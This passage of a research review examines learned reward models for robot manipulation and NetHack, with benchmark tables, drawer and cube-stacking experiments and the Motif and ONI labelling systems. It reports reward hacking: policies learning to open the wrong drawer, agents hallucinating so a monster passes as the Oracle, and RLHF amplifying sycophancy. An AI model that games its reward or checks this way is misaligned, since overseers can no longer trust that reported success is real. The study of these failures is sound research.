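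The type of setback matters as well. The general-purpose models detected falls after a dropped object much more often than they predicted falls in general. After a placement at the wrong destination, they detected only 4 to 35% with pairs and 0 to 6% with sequences. A drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress to a model that doesn't check the destination. (CriticHack, which trains policies against a frozen reward, tests what happens when an agent can exploit such mistakes.)

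Specialised models had different weaknesses. RoboReward left its score unchanged on 73% of the steps, partly because it uses only five grades. Most of the others gave fluctuating scores, and the median model predicted a drop in progress on a quarter of the steps where progress was rising. Robometer detected 55% of the drops in which a robot lost something it had achieved, but there were only 66 such drops, from seven attempts.

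### A perfect score for reading the clock

Value-order correlation, a common measure of reward models, would miss all of this. It measures how closely a model's scores follow elapsed time in successful attempts. A program that ignores what the video shows and returns the fraction of it that has elapsed gets a perfect 1.000, but it never detects a fall and gives every attempt the same final score.

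Real evaluators also show a slight bias towards elapsed time. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 attempts with setbacks or an unfinished result. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated more closely with time than with the task state in most of these attempts, but the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

### Final scores are much better

The same models are much more useful for judging finished attempts. In 28 tasks where the robot got further in some attempts than in others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

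Final scores also work as a filter for fully complete attempts. The last column of the table shows the share of fully complete attempts among the 10% with the highest final scores. In a random selection, 47% would be fully complete. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures are for sequence queries.

| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | F1 for falls | Complete attempts in the top tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 | 100 |
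| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 93 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.252 | 90 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.236 | 90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 87 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 0.169 | 40 |

RoboReward almost never detects a setback, but it is an excellent filter because filtering only requires ranking finished attempts, not identifying when something went wrong. A tenth of the attempts is only about 20, so differences of a few points mean little.

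Some evaluators also give failed attempts high scores. Among 34 failed attempts from the first two suites, VLAC-8B gave 72% a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. Flora-Rewarder did so for 3%, but the policies had not trained against its scores, and the rate could be higher for policies that had. Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate the harder an agent optimises against it, so training requires more accuracy than filtering.

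### Models that could say "I don't know"

None of the evaluated interfaces allowed a model to report that the evidence was insufficient. The specialised models always return a score, and the prompts for the general-purpose models required an answer. The pair prompt told them to choose a direction even if the images were ambiguous.

On 22 videos with no view of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models answered "rising" for 55 to 99% of the pairs. This is a reasonable guess in a forced choice, because progress rose in 182 of the 194 steps. With sequence queries, the models kept their scores nearly constant. That is sensible without a view of the task, but the direction test counted it as an error. The results therefore don't show whether the models detected that evidence was missing.

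Other tests suggest that many models recognise when a video doesn't show enough to answer a question, but don't say so unless the prompt invites them to. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair shows enough to answer a question. For the other, a change to the video or the question makes the answer impossible to determine, such as a wall in front of a collision. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a small reasoning budget, declined to answer 21.9% of the questions about blocked views. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the figure rose to 88.9%. Across the whole benchmark, its accuracy on answerable videos fell by only about one percentage point, and it wrongly declined 4.9% of them, up from 1.5%.

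The instruction does not work for every model. Qwen3-VL-8B, which judged the nut-and-peg task and is also the basis of SOLE-R1, did no better on blocked views when given it. Yet Pramono and colleagues could often tell from that model's internal activations whether a video was answerable, so the model had information that its answers did not reflect. A simple classifier trained on activations from one kind of physics scene and tested on another reached an AUROC of up to 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranked an answerable video against an unanswerable one up to 91% of the time.

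Models show a similar reluctance with robot images. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of robot planners, gave models instructions that they should decline, and they did so only 9.2 to 39.0% of the time. Training can help. On safety questions about ambiguous images, *HumblePRM* (2026) raised the share of answers that declined because of unclear visual evidence from 48.66% to 61.55% by rewarding each step of the reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer had no such effect.

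*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer "N/A" when an image doesn't match the demonstration. Among reward models, this is the closest to an "I don't know", though the paper did not specifically test hidden views. The model wrongly answered "N/A" for 0.1% of answerable images taken from the same angle as the demonstration, but for 11.7% of those taken from a different angle. If a reward model treated "N/A" as failure, a change of camera angle would remove credit from more than a tenth of answerable images.

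### Confidence in a comparison

A reward model can also express doubt as a probability. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rank robot states by scoring them from two camera images. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one state is better. The paper first divides the gap by a constant, fitted so that the probabilities match how often the model is right. If two states look identical because the gripper hides the object, they get equal scores, and the model correctly gives each a 50% chance of being better.

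On simulated tasks, the stated probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a more flexible correction reduced this to 0.1 points. But Krack and colleagues note that the two cameras usually showed the whole scene. They did not report separate results for hidden objects.

A model's confidence can be accurate on average but wrong for hidden views. Suppose a model is always 95% confident. If it is right on 97% of the nine tenths of pairs with a clear view and on 77% of the pairs with a hidden view, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.95. Its average confidence matches its overall accuracy, even though it is overconfident by 18 percentage points when the view is hidden. Krack and colleagues also trained agents with the model's scores, but they did not use the probabilities to decide when to withhold a reward.

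### What a zero for the unseen can cost

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, have a rule for missing evidence. Their system rewards models that generate videos of robots. A vision-language model first describes the video without knowing the task, then checks it against a fixed list of requirements. It grades task completion T, physical plausibility P and visual quality V, and combines them as

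(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P).

A clear, plausible video in which the robot does nothing useful has T = 0 and P = V = 1, so the formula alone gives it a score of 0.3. The final rule sets the score to zero if the evidence shows failure or essential content is too unclear to verify. If the evaluation breaks down, the system retries it or leaves the video out of training.

Li and colleagues tested the rule on 60 clips that deserved no reward. The system gave a positive reward to 48 of them without the rule and to none with it. Much of that improvement follows from the formula, which gives any plausible failure a positive score. Only three clips had an unobservable outcome, so the test provides little evidence about hidden views. The researchers also used these clips to develop the system, and an automatic process produced the reference labels.

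The rule gave no zeros to 20 further clips that contained partial or complete progress. This suggests that it handles visible success well, but the test did not measure how often it would give a zero to a success that the camera did not capture.

A robot that learns from such rewards could choose a much worse action. Suppose it can grasp a cup from the side or from above. The side grasp succeeds 90% of the time, but the hand blocks the view in 60% of attempts, whether they succeed or fail. The grasp from above succeeds 50% of the time and is always visible. If a visible success earns 1 and any other outcome earns 0, the side grasp averages 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the grasp from above averages 0.5. The robot learns the worse grasp because it is easier to see, which is the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe.

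The alternative is to discard attempts with an unseen outcome, as OpenAI's 2017 system did when an evaluator answered "can't tell". The side grasp then averages 0.9, and the robot makes the right choice. But discarding would also give a perfect average to a robot that succeeds 20% of the time and hides every failure, because only its successes would count. If unseen outcomes scored zero, it would average 0.2.

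## Training against a fixed reward that mistakes the wrong drawer for the right one

In RRM-Bench-1K, vision-language models often failed to notice when an object was put in the wrong place, but no agents were trained on the models' scores. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against reward models with a similar weakness. The policies got better at the task but also became more likely to perform it on the wrong object.

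### Two drawers and a frozen reward

A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator measures the drawers' positions, so these counts don't depend on any reward model.

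The reward comes from Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made by training the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Robometer takes the instruction and eight frames of an attempt, and returns the probability that the task is complete in the last frame. It serves as both the annotator and a frozen reward.

The robot's policy is a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. Each training run then adjusted it over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but their reward was the distance the middle drawer had actually opened, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

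The table gives the rates of success and wrong-object failure as percentages. The simulation figures come from 512 attempts per policy, and the robot figures from 120 trials per row.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong object, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| True completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
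| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |

Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. The control runs, which trained on true completion, raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so it caused the difference in wrong-object failures.

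Thresholds from 5 to 50 mm gave similar gaps, so the choice of 20 mm doesn't explain the result. The count also understates the problem, because it treats an attempt that opens both drawers as a success. The share of attempts that pulled out the upper drawer, whether or not the middle one opened, rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with true completion.

In a second study with a different starting policy and drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly turned fumbled attempts into completed pulls of either the right or the wrong drawer.

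### A second reward model and a real robot

The second reward model, RoboReward-8B, grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) trained it mainly on successful robot videos, and created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot hadn't carried out. All three training runs against RoboReward-8B increased wrong-object failures, by 11.6 points on average.

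This is useful support, but the two reward models aren't independent. Both started from Qwen3-VL models, and Robometer's training data include the 45,072 examples used to train RoboReward.

The result is still surprising for Robometer, because its developers had found the same fault in RoboReward. The appendices of *Robometer* (2026) describe a test in which a real arm learned to move a bowl. The smaller RoboReward-4B wrongly reported success 45 times, often after the arm had handled another object. Robometer made no such mistake, and the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with it, compared with 55% with RoboReward-4B. A bowl and the objects around it may be easier to tell apart than two drawers in one cabinet.

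Robometer's developers recommend a more elaborate reward for training on a robot. The agent loses a point at every step, regains part of it depending on predicted progress, and the attempt ends once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a set of drawer attempts that Luo and colleagues analysed, this test ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also triggered sooner for the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer spared the agent more of the per-step penalty. Policies trained with this reward in simulation again got better at opening both the right drawer and the wrong one.

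Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, without further training. Policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the effect carries over to hardware, but its size is uncertain. Robometer training also raised the robot's success rate by 6.7 points, though this gain could be due to chance.

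### A good average score that hides a poor comparison

Before training, a developer would probably check whether the reward model can distinguish successes from failures. Robometer correctly ranked 85.0% of success–failure pairs from the starting policy's attempts (an AUROC of 0.850). Its AUROC was 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

The 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Since 352 of the 424 failures were of the easy kind, they made up 83% of the pairs, and Robometer ranked 91.4% of those pairs correctly. The overall figure is the weighted average:

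(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if a reward model ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, for an AUROC of 0 on that comparison, its overall AUROC would still be 0.76. Something close to this happened in the second drawer study, where Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372) but still had an overall AUROC of 0.813.

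When the instruction was changed but the frames were kept the same, Robometer's scores distinguished the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. For "pick up the cup", its scores fell to about 0.01. For "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top drawer, now the correct one, averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

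Lee and colleagues found that reward models with smaller errors on unseen attempts led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. The drawer experiment is compatible with that result, since success did rise. But the result concerns performance on the intended task, and neither overall accuracy nor the success rate measures how often the robot opens the wrong drawer.

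### Why both outcomes become more common

A simple model of training explains the result. Let π₀(τ) be the starting policy's probability of producing an attempt τ, and r(τ) the reward for that attempt. Suppose training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. The probabilities must add up to 1, which adds a constant μ to the condition for a maximum:

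r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β − μ = 0.

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every attempt by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

The next table applies this to the starting policy's three outcomes, with illustrative scores and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/β) | Before × exp(score/β) | After |
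|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.468 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.839 | 45% |

The products add up to 1.878, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Both high-scoring outcomes become more common, and the third becomes less common. The average score before training is 0.26, and when β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. Robometer's real averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so wrong-object failures can become more common without outscoring successes.

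Training harder doesn't solve the problem. With β = 0.1, other failures almost disappear, but success reaches only 54% and wrong-object failures reach 44%. The ratio of successes to wrong-object failures never changes, because their scores are equal.

If the wrong drawer scores slightly higher, at 0.7, the success rate rises to 29% at β = 0.5, then falls to 14% at β = 0.05, below where it started. Luo and colleagues observed such a fall in a restricted version of the experiment that froze the network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs. In two runs with one of the algorithms, successes fell from 22 to 8 out of 128 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107.

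Training the full network only roughly follows the formula. The algorithm limits the size of each update instead of penalizing distance from the starting policy at a fixed rate, and the network can learn behaviour that the starting policy never produced. Luo and colleagues tested the formula by reweighting the 512 starting attempts, with β chosen to match the measured gain in reward. It predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over all eight Robometer runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Because β came from the training result, this tests how the gain is split between successes and wrong-object failures, but doesn't predict its size.

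### A prediction made before training

In a second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or nearly the same red. Half of the starting policy's demonstrations stacked the target and half stacked the decoy, and the policy mostly chose a cube by position. Robometer was also biased by position, giving higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that was the target or the decoy.

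Here a wrong stack mainly replaces a correct one, so it matters which of the two scores higher. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training. The last two columns give the percentage of attempts that stacked the decoy.

| Target's position and decoy colour | Score, target stacked | Score, decoy stacked | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
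| First, near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Rise | 20 | 69 |
| Second, near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No rise | 18 | 0 |
| First, near-red and blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | No rise | 18 | 0 |

All three predictions were correct. In the last two arrangements, Robometer was a good reward, and success rose to 88% and 84%. Swapping the cubes alone changed the same frozen reward from harmful to useful.

The third arrangement also shows that the mix of training episodes affects what the policy learns. Robometer scored the target much higher than the blue decoy, which taught the policy to take the cube in the first position. The policy made the same choice when the decoy was near-red, so wrong stacks disappeared there too, even though training on near-red episodes alone had made them far more common.

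A developer can check the reward model before training by running the starting policy, labelling its outcomes, scoring the same attempts with the reward model and comparing the average scores. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check's predictions held in all nine studies of full training, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. On video from the starting policy's real-robot trials, wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too, though there were only ten such failures.

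However, the developer has to know which outcomes compete. The drawer version of the check compares wrong-object failures with the average over all attempts. On the stacking task, those averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.34, so that version would have flagged all three arrangements, two of them wrongly.

A check based on averages can also fail when high scores are rare. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which derives the same condition for language models trained on human feedback, gives an example. One group of answers always scores 1, while the other usually scores 0 but occasionally much more. If the second group scores 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, its average is only 0.1. With β = 1, though, its probability is multiplied by about 221 before rescaling, and the first group's by about 2.7. The robot check could miss a few wrong-object attempts with very high scores in the same way.

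### Putting the other drawers back

One correction changes the frames that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the simulator moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, renders the eight frames again and sends them to the same frozen Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers closed. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

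Policies trained on these scores did as well as those trained on true completion. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, three runs each ended with no wrong stacks and 102 to 106 successes out of 128, up from 24. On the real robot, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

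Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the improvement came from the reset. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved failed on the drawer task. The starting policy succeeded 88 times, but in 85 of those successes it had shifted another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training with this rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

The correction needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides side effects. If a robot knocks over a glass while opening the drawer, the edited frames show the glass upright, so the reward does not penalize the accident.

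### A classifier with correct labels

The other correction uses labels from the simulator. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise success on the drawer task from features of the policy's camera images. They trained it on 384 attempts, 91 of them successful, and then froze it. In the second drawer study, the classifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 overall, so the formula predicted that these failures would become less common.

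| Reward, second drawer study | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The small decreases in wrong-object failures are within the margin of error, but the advantage over Robometer alone is clear. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave no measurable benefit over the classifier alone.

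This experiment is fairly close to a relabelling round with a correct annotator. Of the 384 labelled attempts, 288 came from earlier development policies, including some that had been trained against the learned reward. But the classifier didn't receive new labels during the reported runs, and no comparison classifier was trained only on the starting policy's attempts. The experiment therefore shows that correct labels help, but not how much of the benefit came from on-policy data.

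### More labels from the same annotator

OpenAI's robot hand learned its false grasp during training, whereas the starting policy here already opened the wrong drawer in 72 of 512 attempts, and Robometer already overrated those attempts. A second round of labelling would therefore mostly add more examples of the same state, which occurred in about 128 of 512 attempts after Robometer training, rather than reveal a new kind.

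If Robometer labelled those attempts, it would probably give them high scores again, and a reward model trained on the labels would learn that opening the upper drawer is nearly as good as opening the middle one. This is an inference, because Luo and colleagues scored the trained policies' attempts but didn't retrain a reward model on new labels. In the second drawer study, Robometer's AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was 0.365 for the starting policy and 0.401 after training against Robometer, so it still ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not.

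The frames show which drawer is open, so an annotator that matches the instruction to the right drawer could correct the error from the same frames. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples of the right action applied to another object in the scene. Robometer's training included videos paired with instructions from different tasks, but a model can reject many of these pairs just by recognising the kind of action. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) creates harder examples by editing images so that the gripper approaches or holds the wrong object while the robot's pose stays the same.

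Correct examples can also help without retraining, by supplying information about failure that the model's own scores lack. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) put videos of failed attempts, with a reward label for each moment, into a vision-language model's prompt. Accuracy improved by about 10% even on the hardest tasks, tool use and pouring liquid. In one case, the model did not lower its score when the robot dropped a wiper until its prompt included such an example.

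## NetHack: labels made once in advance and labels made during play

Two systems for the computer game NetHack allow a rough comparison between labels fixed in advance and labels made during training. Motif (2023) learns its reward from other agents' games, while ONI (2024) labels what the agent encounters as it learns. In both, the annotator is a language model that reads the game's short text messages, whereas RL-VLM-F's annotator compares images. The comparison is therefore relevant to coverage and missing information but not to vision. It is also dated, because the annotators, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, are far weaker than current models.

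NetHack is a game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters, and has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the entrance. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and winning takes tens of thousands of steps or more. Researchers use a version called the NetHack Learning Environment, which adds tasks, such as reaching a certain level of the dungeon, with their own rewards.

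### Half a million comparisons before training

To build the annotation set for *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an existing NetHack agent on the game's score for a billion steps and recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps. They did this ten times from different random starts, which produced about 10 million observations of play at many levels of skill. They drew 500,000 pairs from these observations.

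Only 10 to 20% of NetHack's screens show a message, such as "The door opens." The annotator, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, received two messages at a time. It was prompted to write down what it knew about the game, analyse each message, and then choose the one more likely to lead to progress, or neither. The prompt gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples of progress.

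The reward model, a small network that reads a message letter by letter, learned from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. When the annotator chose neither message, the loss was

−½ ln P(A over B) − ½ ln P(B over A),

which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

The researchers turned the scores into a reward in three steps. They first rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then set every score below the median to zero, to reduce the noise from an imperfect annotator. Finally, they divided each remaining score by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message with a score of 1.6 gives a reward of 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second and 0.06 the third. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … approaches 1.2, so an agent that keeps triggering the same message forever earns only about 20% more than if it had seen the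 message once.

Without the division by N³, agents got stuck in endless loops. The annotator favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but the agent could not use them in this version of the game. The division reduced the problem without any new labels.

The agent's total reward was

r(o) = α₁ r_message(o) + α₂ r_game(o),

where r_game is the reward for the task. The weight α₁ was 0.1, and α₂ was 0.1 for the game's score and 10 for tasks with rare rewards. In some experiments α₂ was 0, so the agent learned from the messages alone. Klissarov and colleagues chose, for simplicity, not to update the reward model on the agent's own data, so it was a frozen reward.

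Agents trained only on the message reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. On two tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents with the task reward alone never succeeded, and adding a standard bonus for novelty didn't help. Motif made significant progress on both tasks.

Agents trained with the message reward also played more like people. Killing the pet that accompanies the player earns points, and agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games. Agents trained on the message reward alone killed it in 33.4% of games, though this rate varied widely between runs.

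The frozen reward didn't need all 500,000 pairs. In one test, Klissarov and colleagues discarded pairs from the best and worst games, and in another, from every game above a certain score. Performance barely fell as long as about 100,000 pairs remained, even when no labelled game had scored more than 700, but it collapsed when only a few tens of thousands were left. Each cut reduced both the variety and the number of pairs, so the tests don't show which reduction caused the collapse.

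### Hallucinating the goal

One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents with both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, but they almost never left the first level. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 40%.

The agents had learned to wait, often for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appeared, then kill and eat it. Eating it causes hallucinations that give other monsters random appearances. The agents then stayed close to a monster without attacking it, and if it happened to look like the Oracle before the hallucination wore off, the environment marked the task complete.

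Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. The agent learned to survive and fight from the message reward, and the task reward led it to use those skills this way. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards together can cause a problem that neither causes alone.

The environment's own check caused the false positive because it went by appearance, so a round of labelling on the agent's messages would probably not have removed it. Finding the Oracle gives a reward of 50, which becomes 500 after multiplying by the weight of 10. A message one standard deviation above the average adds 0.1. If the annotator had rated every message about hallucination as bad, the median rule would have set the rewards for those messages to zero, but the agent would still have received the 500.

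Changing the success check worked. In a second version of the task, the agent succeeded only if it was not hallucinating. Motif still found the Oracle, though less often.

The trick also disappeared when Klissarov and colleagues had Llama 2 relabel the same 500,000 pairs using a slightly reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning. Agents trained on the new labels went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The new prompt doesn't mention hallucination, so the improvement looks like luck, and another rewording might bring the trick back.

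A larger annotator may even have increased reward hacking. Agents succeeded much more consistently on the original Oracle task when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 provided the labels than when the 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions did. If those agents used the same trick as the ones Klissarov and colleagues examined, better labels led to more reward hacking, the opposite of what happened with CLIP and the kneeling humanoid.

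### What the messages leave out

Motif's reward model receives only the message, not the map, the player's health or the current dungeon level. It therefore gives every screen without a message the same score before the division by N³. If the agent is about to die on one such screen and has just reached safety on another, both screens still get the same score, and more labels wouldn't change that.

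A message can also mean different things in different situations. The reward model gave one of its lowest scores to "Everything looks SO boring now." NetHack prints this message when a hallucination wears off, which is usually good news for the player, although it reads like a complaint.

Some errors came from the annotator instead. In one sample answer that Klissarov and colleagues print, Llama 2 describes a staircase up, mentioned in the message, as a way deeper into the dungeon. They also noticed that its labels generally favoured longer messages. In both cases the text contained enough information for a correct label, so a second round with the same model and prompt would probably have repeated these errors.

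Messages alone were not enough for more specific goals. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) used separate rewards for skills such as going up, going down and trading with shopkeepers. It added the player's experience level and dungeon level to the annotator's input, and described each observation by how it differed from the one 100 steps earlier. The annotator could then tell whether the agent had recently gone up or down, which a message about a staircase doesn't show. The reward models received the same differences when scoring observations.

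### Labelling while the agent plays

ONI, the system in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), doesn't need a separate dataset. The experiments ran 480 copies of the game at once, with the annotator, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on another machine. As the agent plays, the system sends some of the game's messages to the annotator, stores the answers and updates the reward. The game doesn't wait for the annotator, and training kept 80 to 95% of its normal speed, about 26,000 to 30,000 game steps a second.

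The annotator is much slower than the game. It labelled about 810,000 messages during 2 billion steps, or 0.04% of the agent's observations. The system queues single messages and sends the newest to the annotator first, so the labels follow the agent's current behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward.

- *Retrieval* stores each message with a label of 1 if the annotator considers it extremely helpful and 0 otherwise. When the message appears again, the agent receives the stored label. A message without a label earns nothing.
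- *Classification* trains a network on the same yes-or-no labels. The reward is 1 if the network's estimated probability of "helpful" is above 0.5, so a message can earn a reward before anyone has labelled it.
- *Ranking* uses comparisons between two messages and the Bradley-Terry formula, as Motif does. Since the set of labels keeps growing, the system rescales the scores with a running mean and standard deviation.

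Retrieval never extrapolates, so it can't produce false positives that way, but it misses every helpful message that the annotator hasn't reached yet. Classification can recognise those messages, but it can also extrapolate wrongly and reward unhelpful ones. Both give the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds, whereas ranking can give more for the larger find. All three divide the reward by N³, as in Motif.

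With retrieval and classification, ONI doesn't send a message to the annotator again once it has a label, so if Llama mislabels the staircase message the first time, the wrong label remains for the whole run. Later labelling only covers new messages, so it never corrects earlier mistakes.

### Similar results without the earlier dataset

Zheng and colleagues reran Motif and compared it with ONI on four tasks, with five training runs per method. They present the scores as graphs, without a table of values. The last column below covers ONI's classifier, the best overall of its three methods.

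| Task | Agent with the task reward only | ONI's classifier compared with Motif |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the game's score | Does reasonably well | Matches Motif |
| Reach the staircase on level 3 | Fails | Matches Motif |
| Reach the staircase on level 4 | Fails | Matches Motif |
| Find the Oracle | Fails | Falls short of Motif but still does well |

Retrieval often performed nearly as well as the classifier, probably because the same helpful messages keep appearing early in the game. Ranking did not significantly outperform the classifier. When agents trained without any task reward, those using ranking reached the highest experience level, while those using classification collected more gold, reached deeper dungeon levels and explored more.

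By Zheng and colleagues' count, ONI used a third fewer steps in total than Motif. Each agent trained for 2 billion steps, and Motif's dataset took another billion. Under the original recipe, with ten training runs of a billion steps each, the dataset would take 10 billion steps. However, one such dataset can be reused for any number of later tasks.

ONI also has a practical advantage over Motif, because it can start without a trained agent to collect data. Motif's dataset came from agents trained on the game's score, which rises often enough to learn from. In an environment where every reward is rare, there may be no such agent.

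### Timing was not the only difference

Motif and ONI's classifier differ in more than when the annotator does its work.

| | Motif | ONI's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the messages | Other agents, trained on the game's score | The agent itself |
| Question to the annotator | Which of two messages shows more progress? | Is this message extremely helpful? |
| Number of labels | 500,000 pairs | About 810,000 single messages |
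| Examples in the prompt | None | Four messages with answers |

Annotator size is the easiest possible explanation to set aside. Zheng and colleagues ran Motif with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the score and Oracle tasks, so they used the smaller one from then on. Size had mattered a great deal with Llama 2 in 2023.

The number of labels also seems to make little difference. Giving the annotator four GPUs instead of one greatly increased the number of labels but did not significantly change the results on the same two tasks. Many of the extra labels were probably redundant.

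The type of label is harder to rule out. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) found that a language model's preferences led to much better NetHack agents than scores it gave directly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning with skills, similarly argues that direct answers can detect success but often lack the nuance of comparisons. ONI's yes-or-no labels fall somewhere between the two methods, because the agent's reward comes from a classifier trained on the labels, not directly from the annotator.

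ONI's ranking version uses the same type of label and the same prompt as Motif, so comparing the two comes closest to testing the effect of when labels are made. But ONI's messages come from a different source, and its reward model receives other information about the game state as well as the message.

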